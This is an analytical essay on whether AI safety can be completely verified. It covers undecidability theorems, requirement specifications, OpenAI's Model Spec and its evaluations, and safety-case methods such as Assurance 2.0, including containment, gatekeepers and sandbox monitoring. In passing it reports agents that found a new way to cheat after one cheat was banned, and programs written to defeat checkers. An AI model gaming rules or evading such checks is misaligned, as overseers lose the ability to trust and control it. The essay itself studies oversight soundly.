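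Other update rules do make a program's future behavior undecidable. Suppose the new version ignores its input, searches through the old version's answers for a zero, and stops when it finds one. Even if the old version answers every input, no general method can tell whether the new one will. But some updates are harmless. If each update adds one to every answer, a program that answers every input will still do so after any number of updates, even though its answers keep changing. Whether safety and self-improvement conflict therefore depends on which updates the designers allow. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the updates can avoid the theorem, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. Nobody knows how much would be lost. The paper's use of "narrow" is also unusual, since it would include a model with frozen weights, however many tasks the model could do.

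The paper argues that adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be general itself and would need its own supervisor. This argument doesn't apply if the AI has to supply a proof that a small, fixed program can check. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement separately and objects that the AI could not then take safe actions whose proofs are too long. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't make complete verification impossible.

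### Rules about the code itself

Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. Fox distinguishes this from how the program computes it, including its speed and number of internal states. A computer can easily decide whether a program has exactly ten states, even though some programs do and others don't.

Fox thinks many of the traits people want in an AI are partly of this kind. For example, a self-driving bus with 20 schoolchildren on board might have less than a second to choose between three dangerous paths. A program that works out the right choice too late isn't behaving morally. If being moral depends partly on speed, Rice's theorem alone can't show that morality is undecidable. Fox makes a similar objection to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used the theorem in 2021 to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an AI is safely contained.

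This is correct, but it doesn't show that any of these traits is decidable. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it both has an even number of lines and eventually stops, even though the lines are easy to count.

Rules about code are more useful as a substitute for questions about behavior. Suppose an AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper must block any that would open a vault. If only one command can open the vault, the gatekeeper could reject every program that contains it. The check is quick, and every program that passes is safe. But the gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs, such as one that opens the vault only after finding a number that is both even and odd, since no such number exists.

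Pérez-Acle proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Any checkable rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also leaves out some safe program only about as long as the rulebook. Limiting how long programs can run makes every rule decidable, but an always-correct checker would need almost the full time limit for some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such difficulties were rare and came mainly from programs written to defeat the checker. Attackers may well write such programs, but a strict gatekeeper can reject them.

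### Complexity and compliance

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification fails even for single interactions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. Hasan encodes an interaction, including the AI's input, its output and the policy that applies, as a string x. The argument also requires compliant strings to be plentiful, meaning that for some fixed number d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the strings of length m comply with the policy.

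The main theorem is that, for large enough n, no fixed, sound formal system can prove any statement of the form "x complies, and x has complexity above n". Suppose one could. A short program could then search the system's proofs until it found such a statement, and print its x. The program would consist of a fixed-length part and the number n, which takes about log n bits, so for large n it would be much shorter than n bits. But since the program prints x, the complexity of x would be below n, which contradicts the statement.

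Hasan then states as a corollary that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about proving two claims together, and one of them, the claim about complexity, is already unprovable by itself when n is large, whatever the policy.

A policy under which x complies if it has an even number of digits shows the gap. For every even length, all the strings comply, so there are easily enough to meet the assumption. A verifier can prove compliance by counting the digits, and this works for every compliant string, including the most complex ones. It doesn't need to prove that those strings are complex, which it cannot do. More generally, if a program can check whether a single interaction follows the policy, a record of the program's run serves as a proof. The paper's own remedy is to attach a proof of compliance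 to each interaction, which assumes that the proofs exist.

### Two meanings of "complete"

A verifier is complete, in the logician's sense, if it approves every safe program. The theorems show that no verifier for programs in general can do this without also approving some unsafe ones. An engineer who calls the safety work on a product complete usually means that the work on that one product is finished. The engineer's verifier may reject any number of other safe systems, as long as it approves the one to be released and never approves an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about gatekeepers, who don't have to classify every program. They need a checkable list that contains everything they are obliged to admit and nothing they must refuse.

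None of these results settles whether it is practical to prove something useful about a large language model, perhaps one with a filter around it. They also take the definition of safe behavior as given. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge. Jilk argues that for agents that act in the physical world, rules that guarantee good outcomes would also require a complete world model.

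## The view that open-ended models have no complete list of requirements

Proofs of safety and theorems about the limits of such proofs both start from a statement of what counts as safe. Some researchers doubt that anyone could write that statement in full for a general-purpose model, because people value such a model for handling tasks nobody listed. If they are right, there is no complete list of requirements for developers to finish working through.

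### What a safety claim has to rule out

Calling a metal rod safe means claiming that it won't fail in some stated way, such as bending under a given load. In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, Manheim argues that a developer who calls a language model safe without saying what would make it unsafe is claiming nothing. He compares this to calling the model "qwrgz". A listener can't agree or disagree, only ask what the word means.

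One reader objected that a car fitted with a given rod is equally safe whether or not a safety standard for such rods exists, though using the rod without a standard would be foolish. Another pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though there is no standard for grizzly bears. A third replied that people recognize some harms without a standard and can try to provoke them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried and failed to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things, which is some evidence that this was hard to do.

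These replies distinguish the rod's strength from what anybody knows about it, and Manheim accepted the distinction. He narrowed his claim to say that nobody can call a system safe in a specific way if nobody can say what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that way. He also agreed that a rough idea of harm is enough for a rough claim of safety. He objected to developers who offer no idea of what could go wrong and treat the lack of a reason to worry as evidence of safety.

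The narrower version is hard to dispute and doesn't require a complete list. Testers can claim that a model won't help an amateur make a nerve agent, and check only that. But ten such claims wouldn't justify calling the model "safe" without qualification, because that would also cover harms nobody named.

### An AI that founds a company

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought that developers could write the list. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes posts in which he urged AI researchers to adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions (2021) and to "actually write a damn specification" (2022). He pictured hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviors and error tolerances for each area of application. This would be something like a sensor's data sheet, but much longer.

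Byrnes replies with the example of an AI whose owner wants it to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company on its own. Bezos had no specification to follow when he started Amazon in 1994, and the company later built a cloud computing business, an idea that didn't exist when he started. The AI founder would typically be working on a task that nobody can imagine now, using methods nobody has invented, and judging its success by a feel for the business that would take a person years to acquire. It would also make decisions too fast for people to check. If its owner could write down the right action for every situation, the AI would be worth far less.

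This is convincing as an argument about tasks, but a safety specification doesn't have to cover everything a system does. The owner could leave the business strategy open and still forbid fraud. Byrnes considers this and answers that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys "don't break the law" either. That is a serious problem, but it is about making a system meet a requirement, whereas the first argument was that nobody can write the requirement.

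Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, make a more formal argument about AI that keeps producing new things, such as scientific discoveries. Let Mₜ be an observer's ability to predict the system after seeing its outputs up to time t, and let L be the size of the prediction error. The system counts as novel if, for every later time t′, there is a still later time t* such that

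E[L(Mₜ, A at t′)] < E[L(Mₜ, A at t*)]

where A is the system's output and E is the average. In other words, an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the errors of such a system in advance. They define its safety instead as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, even when the outputs are new.

The conclusion that open-ended models have no complete list of requirements is too strong. A program that composes ever stranger music could count as open-ended, yet its owner can say in advance that it must never spend money, and a payment gateway can enforce that rule. Open-endedness does make it hopeless to list every bad output by studying past ones. Many of today's models also fall outside the argument, since Sheth and colleagues don't count a language-model agent as open-ended just because it acts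 on its own or keeps adapting.

### Listing losses instead of tasks

One reader suggested to Byrnes that engineers needn't specify everything a system does if they carefully specify what must not happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, takes this approach. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or theft, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss if conditions outside its control turn bad. In the reader's example, lightning must not strike a certain device. Engineers can't control lightning, so they treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as the hazard and design the system to prevent that.

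Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and organizations. They then use four headings to ask how each action a controller can take might create a hazard. The table applies these headings to the AI agent that pays a company's bills.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example for "send a payment" |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when needed | The agent misses an insurance premium, and the cover lapses |
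| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | The agent pays a forged invoice |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent pays a supplier before anyone checks the delivery |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends |

Finally, the analysts look for causes, such as a misread email or a manager who assumes somebody else is checking. The analysis shows that the gateway's $1,000 daily limit achieves little on its own. It caps the daily loss from a forged invoice but does not prevent the payment, and it could cause the first failure in the table if the premium were $1,200.

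STPA can find hazards that other methods miss. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who used it to find previously unrecognized hazards in a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions and in face recognition for criminal justice. But each of those systems had a specific function, and analysts could work out its hazards from that function and the system's surroundings. For a general-purpose model, Bloomfield and Rushby point out, analysts would have to consider every function it might perform and every place it might be used. The list of hazardous states therefore grows whenever someone gives the model a new tool or job, even though the list of losses can stay short and stable.

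### Principles, and the problem of letter and spirit

Byrnes suspects that a workable specification would describe an AI's motivation or disposition instead of its actions, though he doesn't know what it would look like. The company Anthropic has tried something similar in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which distinguishes between giving its Claude models clear rules and cultivating good judgment. The document keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains what Claude should weigh when making a decision, including in situations that rules might not anticipate. Anthropic compares this to trusting an experienced professional instead of handing over a checklist.

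Anthropic's previous constitution for Claude was a few dozen short instructions, one of which was to choose the response that made the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user. The new one is more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. Moving from rules to principles made the document much longer because Anthropic now gives its reasons.

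Byrnes argues that a long list of prohibitions is pointless whether the AI obeys its letter or its spirit. A smart AI that obeys only the letter and is trying to get things done will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI obeys the spirit, the list could just read "Don't do bad things", because designing an AI that reliably follows the spirit of 300 pages is no easier than designing one that reliably follows the spirit of that one sentence.

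Some evidence already supports the point about loopholes, since Philipp's agents found a new way to cheat after a rule banned the first. The point is weaker when a separate program, such as the payment gateway, enforces the rule, because the agent's interpretation of the rule then makes no difference.

The point about the spirit of the list assumes that the list's only purpose is to make the AI behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives other purposes. People disagree about what is bad, and a more intelligent model won't settle the disagreement for them. For example, OpenAI wants its models to help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first raising ethical objections. Another developer might want the opposite, and neither policy follows from "Don't do bad things". Once the rule is in writing, the public can argue about it and testers can check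 whether models follow it. So although Byrnes's dilemma shows that a longer list won't make an AI obey, developers may still need one to decide what they want it to do. OpenAI partly agrees with Byrnes, and expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions that nobody can reduce to explicit rules.

### How one list has changed

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave and is a practical test of Achiam's proposal. The table lists the main changes announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and *Model Release Notes* (2026).

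| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| February 12, 2025 | Major revision, with a section meant to cover every reason for refusing a request |
| September 12, 2025 | Rules for agents on staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects |
| October 27, 2025 | Extension of the self-harm guidance to delusions and mania; new section on users' ties to other people |
| December 18, 2025 | New section on users under 18 |
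| August 18, 2026 | New section on being clear about capabilities and limits; removal of outdated guidance for older models |

The list has mostly grown, partly to cover new products and partly to fill existing gaps. OpenAI added rules for agents after it released a product that could act on a user's behalf, which extended the list to a new operating domain. But people with delusions could already use ChatGPT in February 2025, and OpenAI didn't add guidance on how to respond to them until eight months later. The section on refusals also didn't stay comprehensive for long. By December, OpenAI had added further limits for teenagers, including on some kinds of roleplay. OpenAI expects the document to keep expanding as its models gain capabilities, and says it doesn't claim that anyone can write down everything that matters.

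A growing list of requirements might still be getting close to complete. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman to show why this is hard to tell. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will almost certainly have seen every fault in the first system, but only about 1% of those in the second. If they write a requirement for each fault they have seen, and fix it, the first system stops failing, while the second fails 99% as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the serious failures of language models to follow the second pattern. The Model Spec's history is too short to show whether its gaps also follow it.

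OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also gives models instructions for cases that no specific rule covers. A model should work out what the user wants and, if that is unclear, make a safe guess or ask. An agent that is unsure of its user's goals should avoid actions that are hard to reverse, so if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it might offer to archive them instead. Before a long task, the agent and the user should agree on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop. If two of the highest-level rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

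These fallbacks give every case some instruction, so the list is complete in a weak sense. But following the instructions isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's website to a new server may leave the site offline. And "work out what the user wants" calls for judgment, so testers need a further standard to tell whether the model has done it well.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's attempt to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. Researchers at the company tested 225 points from the text with 596 short conversations, an average of fewer than three per point. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models being compared, graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The conversations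 were simple, everyday exchanges, not attempts to trick the model, and a trivial lapse in style counted as much as a dangerous answer. Guo and Wolfe therefore advise readers to compare models with one another and not to take the absolute scores too seriously. OpenAI's approach gives Achiam the written behaviors he asked for, but not the error tolerances, since Guo and Wolfe don't say what compliance rate would be high enough.

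### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with lists that leave things out. One reader told Byrnes that the law already gives a detailed account of what a human Bezos may and may not do, and that courts handle the situations it doesn't specify. OpenAI similarly compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it.

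Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed the idea in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists regard nearly all contracts as incomplete, because the parties can't foresee every circumstance and writing down even those they can foresee would cost too much. Contracts work anyway because the law and social norms supply the missing terms. Suppose a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it, knowing that an employer or a court would expect that. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes might knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need a way to learn and apply the norms people use to fill such gaps.

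The comparison shows that people can rely on an incomplete specification, which weakens the view that safety work needs a complete list of requirements. But people also depend heavily on norms and courts to fill the gaps. A worker who breaks the vase may be fired or have to pay for it, while a model's respect for norms depends on how well its developers trained it. Courts mostly act after the damage is done, which helps only when somebody can repair it or pay for it. Norms also vary, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite research finding that every society shares a few moral principles, such as care, fairness and respect for authority, but weights them differently. For a new kind of business, there may be no norm to apply.

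### Narrowing the operating domain

Engineers can also narrow a system's use until they can write a complete list of requirements. Driving on a freeway is easier than driving on city streets, so the makers of a self-driving car might assure its safety only on freeways and require it to hand over control anywhere else. Developers can restrict language models in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical advice application, which has no reason to send its language model questions about making chemical weapons. Its builders can remove a whole class of hazards by making such requests impossible.

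The system then has to recognize when it is leaving its domain, and engineers have to show that it does so reliably. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to give this job to simple, conventional guards outside the AI. They propose dividing a car's operating domain into smaller ones, each with its own guard. The guard for traffic might use radar and emergency braking, while the one for highways might use longer-range cameras and reduce the car's speed. A separate detector would choose the right guard, and engineers would have to show that it does so reliably too.

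Simple guards may not process enough information about a situation, while a guard that relies on AI can misclassify what is around it. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber self-driving car first detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" or "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path.

The boundaries of a domain are even harder to detect in conversation than on the road. A few lines of ordinary code can block the medical application from accessing a payment system, but telling whether a question about a lethal dose comes from a worried parent or a poisoner requires some understanding of language. Narrowing the domain therefore works best when a simple program can check the boundary, such as which tools the model can use. It also gives up some of the generality that made the model attractive.

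### Certifying a model apart from its use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that a question about AI safety has no answer until somebody specifies a context. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether the sender will use it for marketing or phishing, because the sender can add the malicious link afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse should lie mainly outside the model, such as in systems that scan email for dangerous links.

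Bloomfield and Rushby likewise treat safety as a property of the whole system. A general-purpose model asked to rewrite an essay may be unable to tell whether the user is writing in a second language or plagiarizing. Khanmigo, a teaching assistant built on a language model, has mechanisms to detect that kind of abuse. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can provide assurance for a general-purpose model without knowing the application and its hazards.

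This rules out certifying that a model is safe in general, but it allows narrower certificates. The maker of a metal rod can certify the load it bears at a given temperature without knowing whether it will be used in a crane or a garden fence. The crane's designer then works out whether that load is enough. Similarly, a developer could certify how often a model makes a certain kind of error under stated conditions, and leave the builder of each application to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

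Some findings about a model also hold across many uses, particularly findings about what it can't do. One of Manheim's readers held that only applications can be unsafe, but still thought ARC's tests had shown that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways unless the system using it was already dangerous without it. The reader called this impressive for a new AI model but modest by other standards, and compared it to a carmaker proving that the entertainment system never drives the car off a cliff. Some outputs, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, are so dangerous in nearly any setting that it makes sense for the model itself to refuse to provide them.

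A certificate of this kind would apply only to the version the developer tested. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that fine-tuning a model for a specific purpose can accidentally weaken its protections, so a company that adapted a certified model would need to retest it. The company would also have to show that its application stays within the conditions on the certificate.

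## The view that a safety argument can be complete for a stated use

People who write safety cases argue only that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and they stop when they have dealt with every serious objection anyone can raise. Some researchers want developers to do the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. On this view, a developer could finish the argument for one release of a model, even if nobody could finish it for every possible use.

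### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for example by setting a maximum chance of some harm. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope lists the conditions under which the case holds. An objective has to concern outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available methods" doesn't qualify, because a model can pass good tests and still be dangerous. Reviewers initially assume the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

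Suppose an online bookshop wants to use a general-purpose model as a customer-service agent. Its engineers might write a small case like this.

| Part | The bookshop's case |
|---|---|
| Scope | One version of the model, on the shop's website, for customers who have logged in; it can look up orders and request refunds |
| Objective (top claim) | The agent does no unacceptable harm to the shop or its customers |
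| Subclaim 1 | Refunds that no employee has approved never exceed $5,000 a month |
| Evidence for subclaim 1 | A proof and test records for the separate program that pays refunds |
| Subclaim 2 | The agent never shows customers anyone else's personal details |
| Evidence for subclaim 2 | Code that retrieves only the logged-in customer's orders, and a report by specialists who tried to get around it |
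| Defeater | Employees sometimes type a neighbor's name and phone number into the delivery notes, which the agent can read |

The engineers can deal with the defeater by hiding the delivery notes from the agent. They also need to claim that large refunds and leaked details are the only ways the agent could do unacceptable harm. Without that claim, both subclaims could be true and the top claim false. The argument again needs a closed requirement set, but only for one job at one shop, where a hazard analysis has a reasonable chance of covering what matters.

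Suppose the shop connects the agent to its phone line, where callers give a name and zip code instead of logging in. Anyone who knows a customer's address can then find out what that customer has been reading. The model and the code haven't changed, but the evidence for subclaim 2 depended on the login, so the case no longer holds and the shop needs a new argument before it takes calls.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a much broader scope, in which anyone with a free account can use the model for almost anything. They make up for this with a narrower objective. The developer has to show only that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year, and does so by arguing that the model isn't capable of causing one. So a developer can limit a case by restricting how the model is used or which harms the case covers. The sketch also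 allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Once improvements go beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this argument only as an illustration and don't claim it would be good enough even for near-term models. An argument from inability also no longer holds once a model can do the harm. The developer must then argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model won't use the ability, and both are harder to show.

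### When the argument is finished

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) take their test of completion from the theory of knowledge. The argument must be indefeasible, meaning that no new information anyone can credibly expect would change the decision. This doesn't require certainty. The bookshop can finish its case knowing that some customers will forget to log out of a library computer, as long as somebody has considered the problem and decided what to do about it. The case fails if there may be serious doubts that nobody has thought of, or if nobody has decided what to do about a known doubt.

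According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Assurance 2.0 assesses a case from positive, negative and residual perspectives. The positive part is the argument itself. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. If the developer can't achieve that yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder claim that something is missing. That claim has no evidence behind it, so everyone can see the gap.

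Evidence has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several ways to measure this, including one by Kemeny and Oppenheim. If c is the claim, ¬c its negation and e the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

Suppose the bookshop's evidence is that nobody saw another customer's details in 1,000 ordinary chats. If the agent never leaks, the chance of a clean record is 100%. If it leaks only when someone tampers with an order number, ordinary customers would probably not notice, and the chance might still be 95%. The weight is then 0.05/1.95, or about 0.03, so the clean record is almost no evidence for the claim. If specialists would find such a leak 80% of the time and they find nothing, the weight is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend exact numbers in most cases, and think "low", "medium"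 and "high" will usually do.

In the negative part, the team looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as the neighbor's phone number in the delivery notes. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, the specialists may have tested an earlier version of the agent. The team can close a defeater by showing through closer analysis that it was mistaken, or by changing the system or the safety case.

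Sometimes the team only has to make a claim more exact. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the evidence for a system's reliability is that it "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the analyst changes the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

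Some engineers track progress by writing the number of resolved defeaters next to the number found. A team that has resolved 38 of 40 would write 38|40. But a team that hardly looked might find three, resolve them all and write 3|3, which looks finished. The score doesn't measure how thoroughly the team searched, and indefeasibility depends on that. This is the weakest point in the completion test, since nobody can inspect the doubts that a search has missed.

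Bloomfield and Rushby sort the residual doubts by how likely they are to matter and how bad the result would be. The developer has to remove any significant doubt or reduce it until it is minor. Minor doubts may stay if they don't add up to something significant and if someone with the authority to accept them does so and records the decision. For example, the bookshop could log customers out after ten minutes, and its manager could then accept in writing the small remaining risk at the library computer.

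### Applying the test to frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that releasing a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In one part of the case, which is a made-up example, the developer claims it could take the model offline within seven days after somebody detects a new type of attack. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure. The defeater is evidence that the developer wouldn't follow the procedure under pressure.

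No test of the model could settle that doubt, because it is about the company. Barrett and colleagues add contextual doubts to the kinds of residual doubt a developer should consider. Their checklist also includes questions about unplanned uses, unintended users, and failures that spread through other systems. For unpredictable risks, they recommend admitting the limits of the evidence and planning how to monitor the model. That is sensible, but it means the case for releasing the model relies on work done after the release.

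Barrett and colleagues also tried to work out how confident a decision-maker could be in the top claim. Small doubts compound across the parts of an argument: if there are n independent parts, all of them necessary, and the confidence in each is p, the confidence in the whole is pⁿ. Even their small fragment, with seven parts, needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach about 95% overall. A complete case would have far more parts. With 100 parts at 99.3%, the overall figure is only about 50%, and getting back to 95% would take about 99.95% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be so sure of claims about the future, such as what attackers will do. They add that several different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it, because the others could still support the claim if one failed.

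They polled 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, over up to five rounds to put probabilities on individual defeaters. The copies gave seven of the eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of holding up. One of the seven, that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, received 67%. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

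These calculations are useful for finding weak parts of a case, but they can't show when it is finished, so in practice someone has to judge whether any serious doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, all of which could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to do better, partly because it applies only to arguments that reviewers have already found sound. But according to Barrett and colleagues, they recommend it for comparing arguments and attach little meaning to the absolute figures. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

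### From release to the whole life of a system

Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about what a safety case should include. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue from the engineers' side that AI developers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Developers typically treat a model as safe, they write, because they could not find problems with it at release. An aerospace company tests its engines, for instance against bird strikes, but it doesn't call an aircraft safe just because none crashed in testing. It relies on careful decisions throughout the design, and the safety case records them from the start of development until the aircraft goes out of service.

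For a model that might help someone make a weapon, the developer would start such a case by recording that the training data includes dangerous material and that, at this scale, nobody can remove all of it. The developer would then explain how later training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, how often that fails, and what further safeguards are in place. Finally, a named person would accept the residual risk or demand more work. Feakins and colleagues also want managers to consider dangers before choosing a design, including the risk that a new architecture will make a model's reasoning harder to read.

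Feakins and colleagues criticize AI researchers for dividing the safety case into pieces. In an influential 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues concentrated on decisions about release and left decisions about training to a possible adaptation of their approach. Hilton and colleagues proposed a separate case for the first stage of training, and implied that arguments about a company's culture matter only for models with limited abilities. Feakins and colleagues think culture matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand.

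A developer knows things about a model's history that tests at release may miss. If engineers removed the instructions for a pathogen from the training data, for example, that is a reason for confidence even if testers don't ask the model the right questions. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engineer can explain why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike, while an AI developer often can't explain why a change in training made a model refuse more requests, or whether it will keep refusing. A record of careful decisions is weaker evidence when nobody can predict their effects, so the safety argument for a model has to rely more on tests at release than the argument for an engine does.

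The two sides also disagree about whether people can use a safety case to decide when to stop testing. Bowen and colleagues, who think safety cases are not enough for AI, cite British Ministry of Defence standards from 1997. On their reading, evaluators only have to confirm one compelling case, and then "testing can stop". A developer could argue either that a model is harmless without safeguards or that its safeguards work, and would not have to test both.

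Feakins and colleagues reply that this is close to a straw man. The ministry has extensive guidance on managing equipment throughout its life, and engineers keep reassessing military systems until the systems are retired. Feakins and colleagues suggest that Bowen and colleagues may have got the wrong idea from the AI safety cases they had read.

This answers the claim that all testing stops. It doesn't fully answer the worry about relying on one argument, because a company can keep monitoring a model it released based on a single argument that turns out to be wrong. Assurance 2.0 addresses that worry better. "The safeguards might fail" is an obvious defeater for any case that depends on safeguards, and one way to resolve it is to test what the model can do without them.

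### Paper safety

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and give the example of a developer who tests a model's hacking skills on tasks that don't reveal them. In the worst case, the result is what engineers call paper safety, where the company produces the document because it has to and reviewers approve it without anyone learning anything about the danger.

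On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, most of it prepared by the manufacturer, BAE Systems. In his official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The Royal Air Force's project team and its independent adviser both accepted the work. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

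The Nimrod case was obviously unfinished by Bloomfield and Rushby's test, because an open hazard is a known doubt that nobody has settled. Someone could have read the list of hazards and refused to sign without learning anything new about the aircraft.

Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to assign people to find flaws in the safety case. The team that writes it first attacks its own argument, then experts from elsewhere in the company do, and finally outsiders do. They compare this to a trial, where each lawyer is biased but the two biases partly cancel out. They cite a review of a missile defense system in which outsiders found that it could launch by accident. One participant attributed this partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison to a trial is fair only if the critics have enough time and access to challenge the developer's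 argument.

Haddon-Cave himself proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger. Clymer and colleagues later used the same name for a separate argument that an AI system is too risky, which reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This objection doesn't seem to apply to Clymer and colleagues' proposal, because it is much closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase.

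The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases as a method. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people worse at finding out what is true, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing paper safety.

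That reply is correct about what a safety case is supposed to be, but the people who approved the Nimrod case could have said the same. Greenblatt is concerned about how people's judgment changes when their task is to argue for a conclusion, and a better definition doesn't change the task. Collecting evidence doesn't remove the problem either, because a company still has to decide at some point whether its evidence is good enough. Without a written argument, outsiders would find it harder to see how it decided.

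### Cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, moves the safety argument to a much earlier stage. OpenAI now thinks developers should be required to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Each new level of ability makes models more complex in unexpected ways, so it is hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

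According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines require the document to cover how the training discourages bad behavior, how the company keeps the model inside its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and how it monitors the model. A second person then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

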